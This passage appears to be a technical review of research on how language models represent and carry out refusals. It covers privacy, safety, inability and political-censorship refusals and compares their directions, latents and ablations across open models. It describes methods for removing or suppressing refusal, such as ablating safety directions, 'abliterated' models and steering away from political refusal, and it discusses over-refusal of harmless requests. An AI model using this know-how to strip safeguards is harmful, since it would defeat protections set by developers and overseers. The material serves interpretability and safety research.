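These rates may be too high because Zhang and colleagues counted nonsensical output as refusal. Such output can occur when the weights change too much, so an edit that broke the model on some inputs would have a higher refusal rate. For email addresses in the Vicuna-7B version, the paper reports a refusal rate of 35% in the text but 79.1% in a table. The false-positive tests contain no personal data, so they cannot detect over-refusal of legitimate requests, such as someone's request to copy the phone number from their own form.

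### Is the privacy direction a safety refusal?

Zhang and colleagues describe their direction as a "composite concept" that includes the recognition that a text is private and the awareness that leaking it could do harm. They say it activates the guardrails the model already has. On this view, the edit strengthens the signal that a text is private, which then triggers the model's ordinary refusal.

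The way they found the direction fits the first half of that account. They contrasted private with ordinary content using statements, so there was no request to decline. Arditi and colleagues instead contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, which almost always also separates refused prompts from answered ones. The edit's selectivity fits too, because the models almost never declined general questions about images, as they should have if it simply pushed every activation toward refusal. A better guess is that the edit adds to a privacy signal present only for some inputs and lifts it over a threshold, which would also explain why the results are so sensitive to *c*.

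The unedited models complied with nearly all requests for personal data in the synthetic sets, so the edit had no working privacy refusal to amplify. The refusals that appeared afterwards must have drawn on something the models had learned for other purposes. Safety refusal is the obvious candidate, but this is uncertain because the models may also have learned to decline when they lack access or knowledge. The word "sensitive" in the introductory line could itself have added some safety-related content to the direction.

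Zhang and colleagues did not compare their direction with the refusal direction or test whether the privacy refusals survive after the refusal direction is removed. Low similarity between the two directions would not be enough to show that the protections are independent. If the privacy signal works by triggering safety refusal, ablating the refusal direction would disable both protections even if the two directions were almost perpendicular.

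## Measurements of whether different refusals share internal features

Researchers can test whether a borrowed refusal shares features with safety refusal by comparing their directions inside the model. In the most extensive such comparison, Joad and colleagues studied 11 sets of prompts in three open chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B). The prompts came from four public collections and covered four broad reasons to decline.

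- Safety and content policy accounts for six sets: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice (all from a collection called SorryBench), and general safety sets from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot.
- Inability accounts for two CoCoNot sets. One has requests beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing an audio file, and the other has requests that treat the model as a person.
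- Missing information accounts for two more CoCoNot sets, with requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer.
- Over-refusal has one set, from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar words, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

For each set, Joad and colleagues computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it declined and on 32 harmless prompts it answered. They measured the activations at one of the formatting tokens just before the reply. All sets except XSTest used the same pool of harmless prompts.

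### How similar the directions are

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. In the two-dimensional examples from earlier sections, the refusal direction was (3, 4) and the unlearning vector was (3, 2), so their cosine similarity is 0.94.

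In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds of refusal, with some pairs close to perpendicular. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of one category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Safety directions were often close to each other (0.92 for hate speech and crime). Between safety-related refusals and refusals for inability or missing information, the cosines were as follows:

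| Safety-related set | Model treated as a person | Beyond the model's abilities | Ambiguous | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, general safety | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| CoCoNot, general safety | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SorryBench, crime | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| XSTest | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Whether different refusals appear to share features depends heavily on which prompts are used to represent safety. CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the direction for CoCoNot's ambiguous requests (similarity 0.72) than to WildGuardMix's safety direction (0.66). Joad and colleagues report that their clusters follow the reason for refusing rather than the source of the prompts, but the source evidently has some influence.

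A cosine near 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because unrelated directions can reach that value by chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, but activations do not spread evenly over that space. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that, at the token where the model is about to start its reply, activations vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. In three of them, the cosine between unrelated directions at that token can reach 0.41 to 0.51 by chance (the 95th percentile). Gemma was not one of the models, but Joad and colleagues took their directions from the same part of the prompt.

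The shared pool of harmless prompts raises the cosines further. If the averages for two kinds of declined prompts and for the harmless prompts were all equally far from each other, they would form a triangle with angles of 60 degrees. The two directions would then have a cosine of 0.5 even with no common refusal component. The values near 0.9 among safety sets are well above this level, but the middling values are weak evidence for or against a common component.

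The XSTest direction contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, so it does not isolate over-refusal, in which a model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts it answered, and the resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction for harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a cosine of up to 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B, with over-refusal directions that differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Ablating the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced over-refusal by less. These results matter for using refusal to enforce forgetting because a question about a contract the model is supposed to forget is also harmless.

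### Steering changes the reason the model gives

The directions had much more similar effects than one would expect from their cosines. Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At high steering strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones with each of the 11 directions. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

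Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but testing at high strength hides some differences between the directions. At a lower strength in Gemma, the four directions for inability and missing information made the model refuse 38% to 40% of harmless prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 56% to 82%. Any of the directions can make the model refuse nearly everything if applied strongly enough, but the safety directions need less strength.

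The reason the model gave for refusing varied most. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it was "not sure what you mean". When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that, as an AI, it was not capable of stealing. Over 25 harmful prompts, this second direction made all of Gemma's refusals cite inability. The same steering had less effect on the reasons given by the other two models, which still cited safety most often, in 48% and 64% of replies.

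The topics of the prompts do not fully explain the style of the refusals. Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities while keeping the subject matter. A direction computed from the rewritten prompts raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting prompts for other kinds of refusal had smaller effects, and two of the six conversions failed.

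The model already refused the 25 prompts, all harmful, without steering, and steering often changed the reason it gave. The wording of a LUNAR-treated model's replies is therefore weak evidence of what caused them.

### Shared latents

To look for common parts beneath the different directions, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a tool, trained separately from the model, that approximates each activation as a sum of features called latents, of which only a few are active at a time:

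$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the fixed direction of latent *j*, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that latent is active in the activation *x*. Two directions with low cosine similarity can still combine many of the same latents in different proportions.

The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 latents at each of the three layers studied. Joad and colleagues ranked the latents for each kind of refusal by how much more often they were active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Any two of these lists shared between 731 and 977 latents, whereas two random lists would share about 61. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals have a small reusable core and a longer tail of latents specific to one or a few kinds. In layer 31, for example, incomplete requests had 106 latents that appeared on no other list, and hate speech had 6.

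The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that 878 to 893 latents appear on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This contradicts their pairwise counts, in which the two least similar lists share only 731 to 787 latents. Using lists of 1,000 may also exaggerate the overlap. If fewer than 1,000 latents distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, uninformative latents fill the remaining places, and a program that breaks ties in a fixed order will pick the same ones for every list.

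A test with much shorter lists gives better evidence that some of these latents affect refusal. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten latents for each kind of refusal and steered Gemma with the average. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. Randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

It is less clear what the shared latents represent. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each latent from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 labelled one latent as requests for messages that harm the public when given examples from all the collections, but as requests for unsupported media when given only CoCoNot examples. The latent might respond to several things, or to something common to both groups of prompts that neither label describes.

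### Why the ablation results seem to conflict

Steering shows that a direction can cause refusals. To find out whether the model's own refusals depend on it, researchers have to remove it, and here moderate cosines have a much larger effect. Suppose that a refusal depends on an activation's score along a unit vector *r*, and that a researcher works with another unit vector *v* whose cosine with *r* is *c*. Steering by $\alpha v$ raises the score by $\alpha c$, so a stronger push makes up for a poor match. For an activation $x = s\,r$, ablating *v* leaves

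$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = s\,(1 - c^2)$$

With a cosine of 0.5, 75% of the score remains after ablation. Changing the strength cannot compensate, because ablation removes everything along *v* and nothing else. So directions that are interchangeable for inducing refusal could still differ considerably in how well ablating them removes it.

Joad and colleagues report two ablation tests that seem to contradict each other. In one, they ablated a single safety-derived direction and tested each category of prompts separately. Gemma had refused every prompt before the ablation. Afterwards, it refused none about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and at most 15% in any other safety-related category. It still refused 34% to 45% in the categories for inability and missing information, so the ablation also removed more than half of those refusals.

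The other test pooled prompts from all the categories. Ablating the direction from the WildGuardMix safety set removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 12.5% of Qwen's. Most other directions from a single set also removed few refusals, although Qwen had exceptions, such as the CoCoNot safety direction, which removed 59.5%. A direction described as a mixture from all 11 sets removed 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen.

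One possible explanation, based on an appendix with results for more vectors, is that the two tests used different vectors as the "safety direction". Joad and colleagues computed a further direction from a curated sample of WildGuardMix, chosen using the dataset's labels for which replies were refusals. In Gemma, ablating this direction removed 75.8% of the pooled refusals, compared with 1.8% for the direction from the original safety set. It removed nearly all the safety-related refusals and a minority of the others, which roughly matches the first test. The table gives the percentage of refusals that each ablation removed, with safety-related refusals before the slash and refusals for inability or missing information after it.

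| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, original safety set | 7.6 / 23.0 | 8.4 / 24.4 | 2.5 / 0.0 |
| WildGuardMix, curated sample | 92.4 / 75.7 | 64.5 / 53.3 | 95.7 / 25.0 |
| All 11 sets (average of five samples) | 36.7 / 31.4 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 57.4 / 16.2 |
| All 11 sets, only short questions with clear refusals (average of five samples) | 56.6 / 40.3 | 72.7 / 52.2 | 96.2 / 35.0 |

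Ablating the original safety direction failed even on safety-related refusals, so its poor result in the pooled test is weak evidence that different kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms. A high cosine similarity between directions also did not guarantee that ablating them would remove many refusals. In Gemma, the hate speech and crime directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but ablating them removed 0.4% and 14.1% of refusals, respectively.

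The appendix also changes how to interpret the high figures for the "mixed" direction. Qwen's 87.1% is the same as the result for the curated WildGuardMix sample, which contains no prompts from the other collections. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples that kept only short questions with clear refusals. Plain mixing removed 35.0% to 45.8% of refusals on average, and in Qwen it ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on which prompts were in the sample.

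The result for the curated safety direction is more informative about borrowed refusals. Joad and colleagues computed this direction from safety data alone, yet ablating it removed three-quarters of Qwen's refusals for inability or missing information, about half of Llama's and a quarter of Gemma's. The Llama figure may be too high, because the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them without any ablation. Even so, these refusals depend substantially on a component shared with safety refusals in Qwen, and much less in Gemma.

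### Several directions within safety refusal

The comparisons so far assume that each kind of refusal has one direction. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to control safety refusal, but this does not rule out other directions that also control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for these by training a vector directly instead of averaging activations. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, while changing its other replies as little as possible.

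They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular vectors that each control refusal, the region is the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

which contains every combination with no negative weights. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

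Perpendicular vectors can thus control the same kind of refusal, and they can also interact. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal vector perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If an activation is (3, 1) and a later layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second, the result is (3, 7). Ablating the first coordinate beforehand leaves (0, 1), and the later layer then adds nothing. The second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 7, although the two axes are perpendicular.

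This led them to a stricter test, representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the normal activation at layer *l* and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ for the activation when *v* has been ablated throughout the model. Two directions *u* and *v* are independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v)$$

Several refusal directions nearly met this condition and still worked, though each additional one was weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together increased compliance with harmful requests, and ablating four or more increased it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone.

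Safety refusal therefore seems to have several partly independent components, and a borrowed refusal could share only some of them. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the vectors toward the same target replies, which limits the evidence for separate mechanisms. They also studied only safety refusal, so their independent directions do not correspond to different reasons for declining. It would be useful to run the same test on a safety direction and a forgetting direction.

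### Detecting a reason, deciding and wording the reply

Two refusals can share features at one point in the computation and differ at another. Roughly, the model has to detect a reason to refuse, decide to refuse, and word the reply. A real network may not separate these stages cleanly, but distinguishing them helps reconcile the measurements.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. At the last token of the user's text, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer therefore grouped with other harmful requests at the earlier token and with other answered requests at the later one. The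 harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues.

They also asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because "No" could also be a refusal. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" even for a plainly harmful request about making a bomb. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, since a general push toward refusal would not cause it.

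Measurements of harmfulness at the end of the user's text can be misleading. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), scores along a harm direction taken at this position depended mostly on the instruction's last token in 71 of 75 training runs. Other experiments support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra could still detect harmfulness in the activations for some non-English requests that the models answered. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation as a weakness and presents a training method that couples the two directions.

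The features that affect refusal also vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson used matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B, replacing parts of one request's activation with the corresponding parts of the other's. As the replaced parts included more of the model's moral content, the effect on its moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal responded to broader moral content. The OLMo result is based on 42 pairs.

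A model asked about a forgotten contract has no harm to detect, so refusals for forgetting and for safety could easily differ at the detection stage and still share the decision to refuse. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors by three methods, including difference in means, and traced which connections between model components carried their effects. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections overlapped by about 90%, and the connections found for one vector could carry most of the effect of another.

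About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer accounted for most of the effect. Attention determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to copy from them, and Cheng and colleagues tested these two functions separately. Holding the choice of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the effect by 8.83% on average across three models, while holding the copied information fixed reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore acts mainly by changing the information that attention passes on. In one part of Gemma's attention, the added information favoured words such as "forbidding", whichever method had produced the vector.

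This is a plausible but unproven reason why the different directions in Joad and colleagues' study had such similar effects. All of Cheng and colleagues' vectors were for safety refusal and were applied at the same layer. Their experiments did not test whether a vector for refusals based on inability or missing information uses the same connections.

Different kinds of refusal are easiest to tell apart at the stage where the model words its reply. The same request can produce a reply about safety, inability or missing context, and the specialised latents may account for some of that variety. If all these refusals depended on the same earlier decision to refuse, differences in wording would do little to protect a restriction, because removing that decision would remove every kind of refusal.

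### How far this applies to borrowed refusals

None of the 11 prompt sets is devoted to copyright, private data or forgotten facts. The closest to forgetting are the CoCoNot sets for inability and missing information, which resemble the imaginary questions used in LUNAR and the unanswerable questions in ReVa. But a model treated with LUNAR may still have the contract date in its weights, whereas a model asked to transcribe a missing audio file has nothing to transcribe. Measurements on an untreated model also would not reveal any new links between a question and a refusal that training creates.

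Joad and colleagues also tested for refusal in a broader sense than the everyday one. Their automatic classifier agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of the replies on which the annotators agreed with each other. In some disputed cases, it counted a request for clarification as a refusal. A model that asks which kind of food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant may be using quite different features from one that declines to reveal an address.

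The three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the autoencoder results cover only Gemma and Llama models. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, which have more internal components and could represent different refusals more distinctly. Qwen and Gemma differed greatly in the ablation results, which is a reason to measure each model separately, even at similar sizes.

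## Removing one kind of refusal and testing the others

If two restrictions rely on one mechanism, disabling that mechanism should disable both. Removal is therefore a stronger test of dependence than measuring how similar two refusal directions are, because the directions can be nearly perpendicular and still feed into the same later step. Researchers have run removal tests on refusals that the model was instructed to make and on refusals of politically sensitive questions. Like refusal-based forgetting, both serve a purpose other than preventing harm.

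### What a removal test can establish

Suppose a model has one component that detects harm, another that detects politics, and a common component that produces a refusal when either detector is active. Removing the common component stops both safety and political refusals, while removing the politics detector stops only political ones, even though both kinds depend on the common component. So if safety refusals survive a removal, they evidently don't need the removed part, but they may still share another part with the refusals that disappeared.

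The removal also has to work on its intended target. For one of the safety directions that Joad and colleagues ablated in Gemma, it did not.

Third, the rest of the model must stay intact, since a damaged model may stop refusing for unrelated reasons. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examined "abliterated" models, which are public versions of open models with the refusal direction permanently removed. The test task gave the models nothing to refuse, and the original versions never refused in 10,800 decisions. Removing the refusal direction still changed how optimistic the models were, and it raised expressed confidence in one model family and lowered it in another.

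### Refusal on instruction

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to control a refusal, and whether the number differs between safety refusal and refusal on instruction. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

For safety refusal, they used 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair. For refusal on instruction, they had the model write both a refusal and a helpful reply to harmless questions, and took the difference in activations between the ends of the two replies. From each set of differences, they extracted one, two, three or five directions by three standard methods. When extracting a single direction, one of these methods is the difference in means.

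Ablating several directions at once works like ablating one. If *P* is the matrix that projects an activation onto the space spanned by the chosen directions, the ablated activation is

$$h' = (I - P)\,h$$

Wang and colleagues scored an ablation by the share of replies that no longer refuse and still make sense:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - M_i)\,Q_i$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 if reply *i* is a refusal and $Q_i$ is 1 if it is coherent, so a garbled reply counts as a failure. For steering, the score is the share of replies to harmless questions that are coherent refusals. If *S(k)* is the score with *k* directions, a behaviour needs *t* directions when

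$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

for both steering and ablation. Control should improve until the set contains *t* directions and then level off.

The ablation tests used four sets of 50 prompts. The first contained harmful requests alone. The second combined harmful requests with an instruction to decline anything harmful, and the third combined them with an instruction to refuse everything. The fourth combined harmless questions with the instruction to refuse everything.

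One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models. Steering with more directions added little, and ablating one suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the model was instructed to decline them. But ablating the safety directions had little effect on refusals when the model was instructed to refuse everything. Because the same ablation had suppressed safety refusals, this is good evidence that refusal on instruction does not depend on the safety direction.

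Even five of the directions taken from instructed refusals did not control refusal reliably. In Llama, the scores for one extraction method largely levelled off at three directions, but ablation remained ineffective on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, ablation changed some refusals but also made the replies much less coherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside safety has a much richer structure than safety refusal.

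That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the two are separate. The safety directions came from the prompt, before the model replied, while the others came from the end of a finished reply and so may represent the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Llama, these other directions failed even on plain harmful requests, where a single safety direction had worked. Refusal on instruction might have a simple control that this procedure did not find.

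### What this implies for system prompts

Developers often restrict a model by writing a rule into its system prompt, for example that it should not discuss customers' contracts. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can still follow such a rule after its safety refusal is removed.

Whether a rule still works after the ablation may depend on its wording. The instruction to decline harmful requests failed when safety refusal failed, but the instruction to refuse everything mostly still worked. The narrower instruction probably failed because the model has to recognise a request as harmful to follow it, and the ablated direction, which came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, may carry part of that recognition. A rule about contracts requires the model to recognise contracts, which should not depend on a harm signal. Wang and colleagues did not test a rule limited to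 a harmless topic, so this remains a prediction.

In Arditi and colleagues' ablation tests, a system prompt preserved most refusals in Llama-2 7B but not in Qwen 7B.

A system prompt's ability to survive ablation has limited practical value, because anyone who can ablate a direction can also delete the prompt. It matters more for hosted models, whose users can do neither. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction might leave the prompt's rule in force, although another jailbreak could cause the model to ignore it.

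### Political censorship as a natural experiment

Several Chinese models decline questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Their developers used ordinary training, without a steering vector, to make them refuse for a purpose other than safety. These models provide a natural experiment on whether this second use of refusal comes to depend on safety refusal.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu et al., 2025) defines censorship as refusals that a model gives because content is politically sensitive. It excludes "soft censorship", such as selective framing, because the model still answers. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) points out that safety training and censorship both stop a model from producing what its trainers do not want, and that which label applies depends on the observer's values. For the question of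 whether the two share a mechanism, it matters more whether the model reacts to potential harm or to a forbidden topic.

A refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model refuses because of censorship or because it detects harm. To help separate the two, *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models help with information operations, includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. The benchmark attributes part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese labs to censorship rather than harm detection. Varying a question's tone can also help. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) wrote political questions at four levels of provocation. Chinese models refused even neutral questions about what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative versions, as one would expect from a model that reacts to tone or possible harm.

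Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also treat political and harmful prompts differently. Cyberey and Evans studied three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found that they skipped the reasoning for 60% to 75% of politically sensitive prompts but only 2% to 5% of harmful ones. In the 7-billion-parameter version, 97% of political refusals came without reasoning, compared with 19% of refusals of harmful requests. They also found a vector that controls this skipping. When they steered against it, the model began to reason about Tiananmen and Taiwan and gave answers it had previously withheld. Although political prompts trigger this skipping far more often than harmful ones, the model could still be making the same decision to refuse in both cases.

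### Political and safety directions across labs

Frank studied nine open models from five labs and compared political and safety directions in four of them and in Yi-1.5-9B, a model from a sixth company. The political direction was the difference between mean activations for 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched controls. The safety direction came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

In the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with cosines of at most 0.07. The directions in Yi were also close to perpendicular. In GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the cosine was 0.93 in layers 4 to 6, fell to 0.51 by layers 15 to 18, and was about zero near the output.

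The exception may reflect the prompts more than the model. When Frank used a broader set of political questions, GLM's early cosine fell to 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. GLM's political direction also changed considerably when Frank resampled the prompts, while Qwen3-8B's barely changed in the middle and later layers. Small samples can be very misleading here, since Yi's cosine appeared to be 0.83 with 8 safety pairs but was 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 safety pairs for such comparisons, and the political direction was based on only 24 pairs.

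### What happened when Frank removed them

Frank removed the directions with a variant of ablation that has an adjustable strength *α*:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

With *α* = 1, this is the ordinary ablation that sets the score along the direction to zero. In Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20. When *α* is 8, an activation with a score of 3 ends at (1 − 8) × 3 = −21. These values therefore push the activation to the opposite side of zero, which is a stronger intervention than removal.

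Frank reports that, after political ablation, three of the four models tested (GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini) gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, with no wrong historical events. They had often answered accurately before ablation too. Among 32 replies from these models, accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. On a separate set of 48 prompts, the three models had each refused only two to five before ablation. Political ablation eliminated those refusals, while ablating unrelated directions, such as one for formality, had small and inconsistent effects.

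In Qwen3-8B, the political and safety directions had very different effects. The replies to political questions broke down as follows.

| Reply | Political direction ablated (96 replies) | Safety direction ablated (48 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Topic lost | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Partly accurate | 0% | 13% |
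| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Without its political direction, the model no longer refused, but it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Frank puts the rate of such confabulation at 72%, which matches the table only if the figure includes replies that lost the topic. Frank believes this model stores facts about the events along the same direction as their political sensitivity. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed to the confabulation, because the replies come from the whole range of *α*, including values at which the model became incoherent.

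The second column is more direct evidence about shared mechanisms. In the table, more than half of Qwen3-8B's replies are still refusals or evasions after the safety direction is ablated, although Frank writes that this ablation removes political censorship. Political refusal in this model therefore depends at most partly on the safety direction. The experiment is also one-sided, because the published results don't include refusal rates for harmful requests after political ablation.

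In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that turn detection into refusal, studying political refusal in Qwen3-8B and refusal of harmful requests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model, one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) appeared to start the process, and heads in later layers strengthened it. Disabling the first head reduced the contributions of most of the later heads tested.

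This similarity does not show that one model uses the same heads for both kinds of refusal, because the two kinds came from different models. The political evidence is also narrow, since Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political prompts, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen.

The follow-up shows another limit of removal tests. A refusal can survive the loss of a component it normally uses if other components are enough to produce it. Disabling the first head in Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left only 8.

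### Removing political refusal while keeping safety refusal

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) computed vectors from politically sensitive prompts that a model refused and ordinary prompts that it answered, and used them to steer the model away from refusal. They then tested whether the steered model still refused, using 340 political prompts and 100 harmful requests.

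Their best method adjusts the difference in means for the natural variation among ordinary prompts. If Δ is the difference and Σ describes how activations for answered prompts vary, the vector is proportional to

$$v \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta$$

where *λ* again keeps the inverse stable. If Δ is (3, 4) and ordinary prompts vary independently along the two axes with variances of 1 and 4, the result is close to (3, 1). The vector relies less on the second axis because ordinary prompts already vary a great deal along it. The best version also gives more weight to prompts that the model refuses or answers consistently.

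The table shows refusal rates before and after steering. All three models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The "broad" data include mathematics, code and everyday conversation as well as questions about China.

| Model | Vector | Political prompts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | Adjusted and weighted, broad data | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| 80B | Weighted only, broad data | 92.4% → 33.7% | 99% → 84% |
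| 80B | Difference in means, China data | 92.4% → 33.2% | 99% → 81% |
| 4B, reasoning | Adjusted and weighted, broad data | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, standard | Adjusted and weighted, broad data | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

The first row shows that most political refusals can be removed while keeping safety refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard a refusal rate of 30% to 40% on the political prompts as a reasonable target, because some of those prompts incite insurrection. They also count as refusals replies that deflect the question or repeat the government's position.

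They suggest that the 80-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to represent different refusals separately, while the smaller models compress them into similar representations. This is plausible, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because whether safety refusal survived also depended on how they computed the vector. They tried eight vectors on the large model, and the other seven reduced refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%.

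Even the first row does not prove that the mechanisms are separate, because García-Ferrero and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount instead of ablating. Subtraction can stop one refusal and leave another that depends on the same direction, if the first is closer to the refusal threshold. The toy model refuses whenever the score along its refusal direction exceeds 5, so it refuses both a political question that scores 6 and a harmful request that scores 8. Subtracting 2 lowers the scores to 4 and 6, so the model answers the political question and still refuses the harmful request. Ablation would set both scores to zero and stop both refusals.

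Steering in the other direction gives some evidence of a common component. García-Ferrero and colleagues added the vector to make the large model decline questions about politics around the world. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. When they tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most general prompts.

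Another option is to remove the topic that triggers the refusal. Yadav and colleagues erased the information that distinguishes political prompts from harmful prompts on other subjects. Refusals of political prompts then fell from 63% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo-7B, so many of Llama's refusals seem to depend on that information. But general damage to the models may account for some of the drop, since the same procedure left LlamaGuard 3, a safety-screening model, unable to produce usable output. Yadav and colleagues report no corresponding rates for harmful prompts on other subjects.

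### Restrictions that stop using refusal

A developer can also enforce a restriction by changing what the model says. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had an automated judge rate the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refused | Average slant of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
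| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

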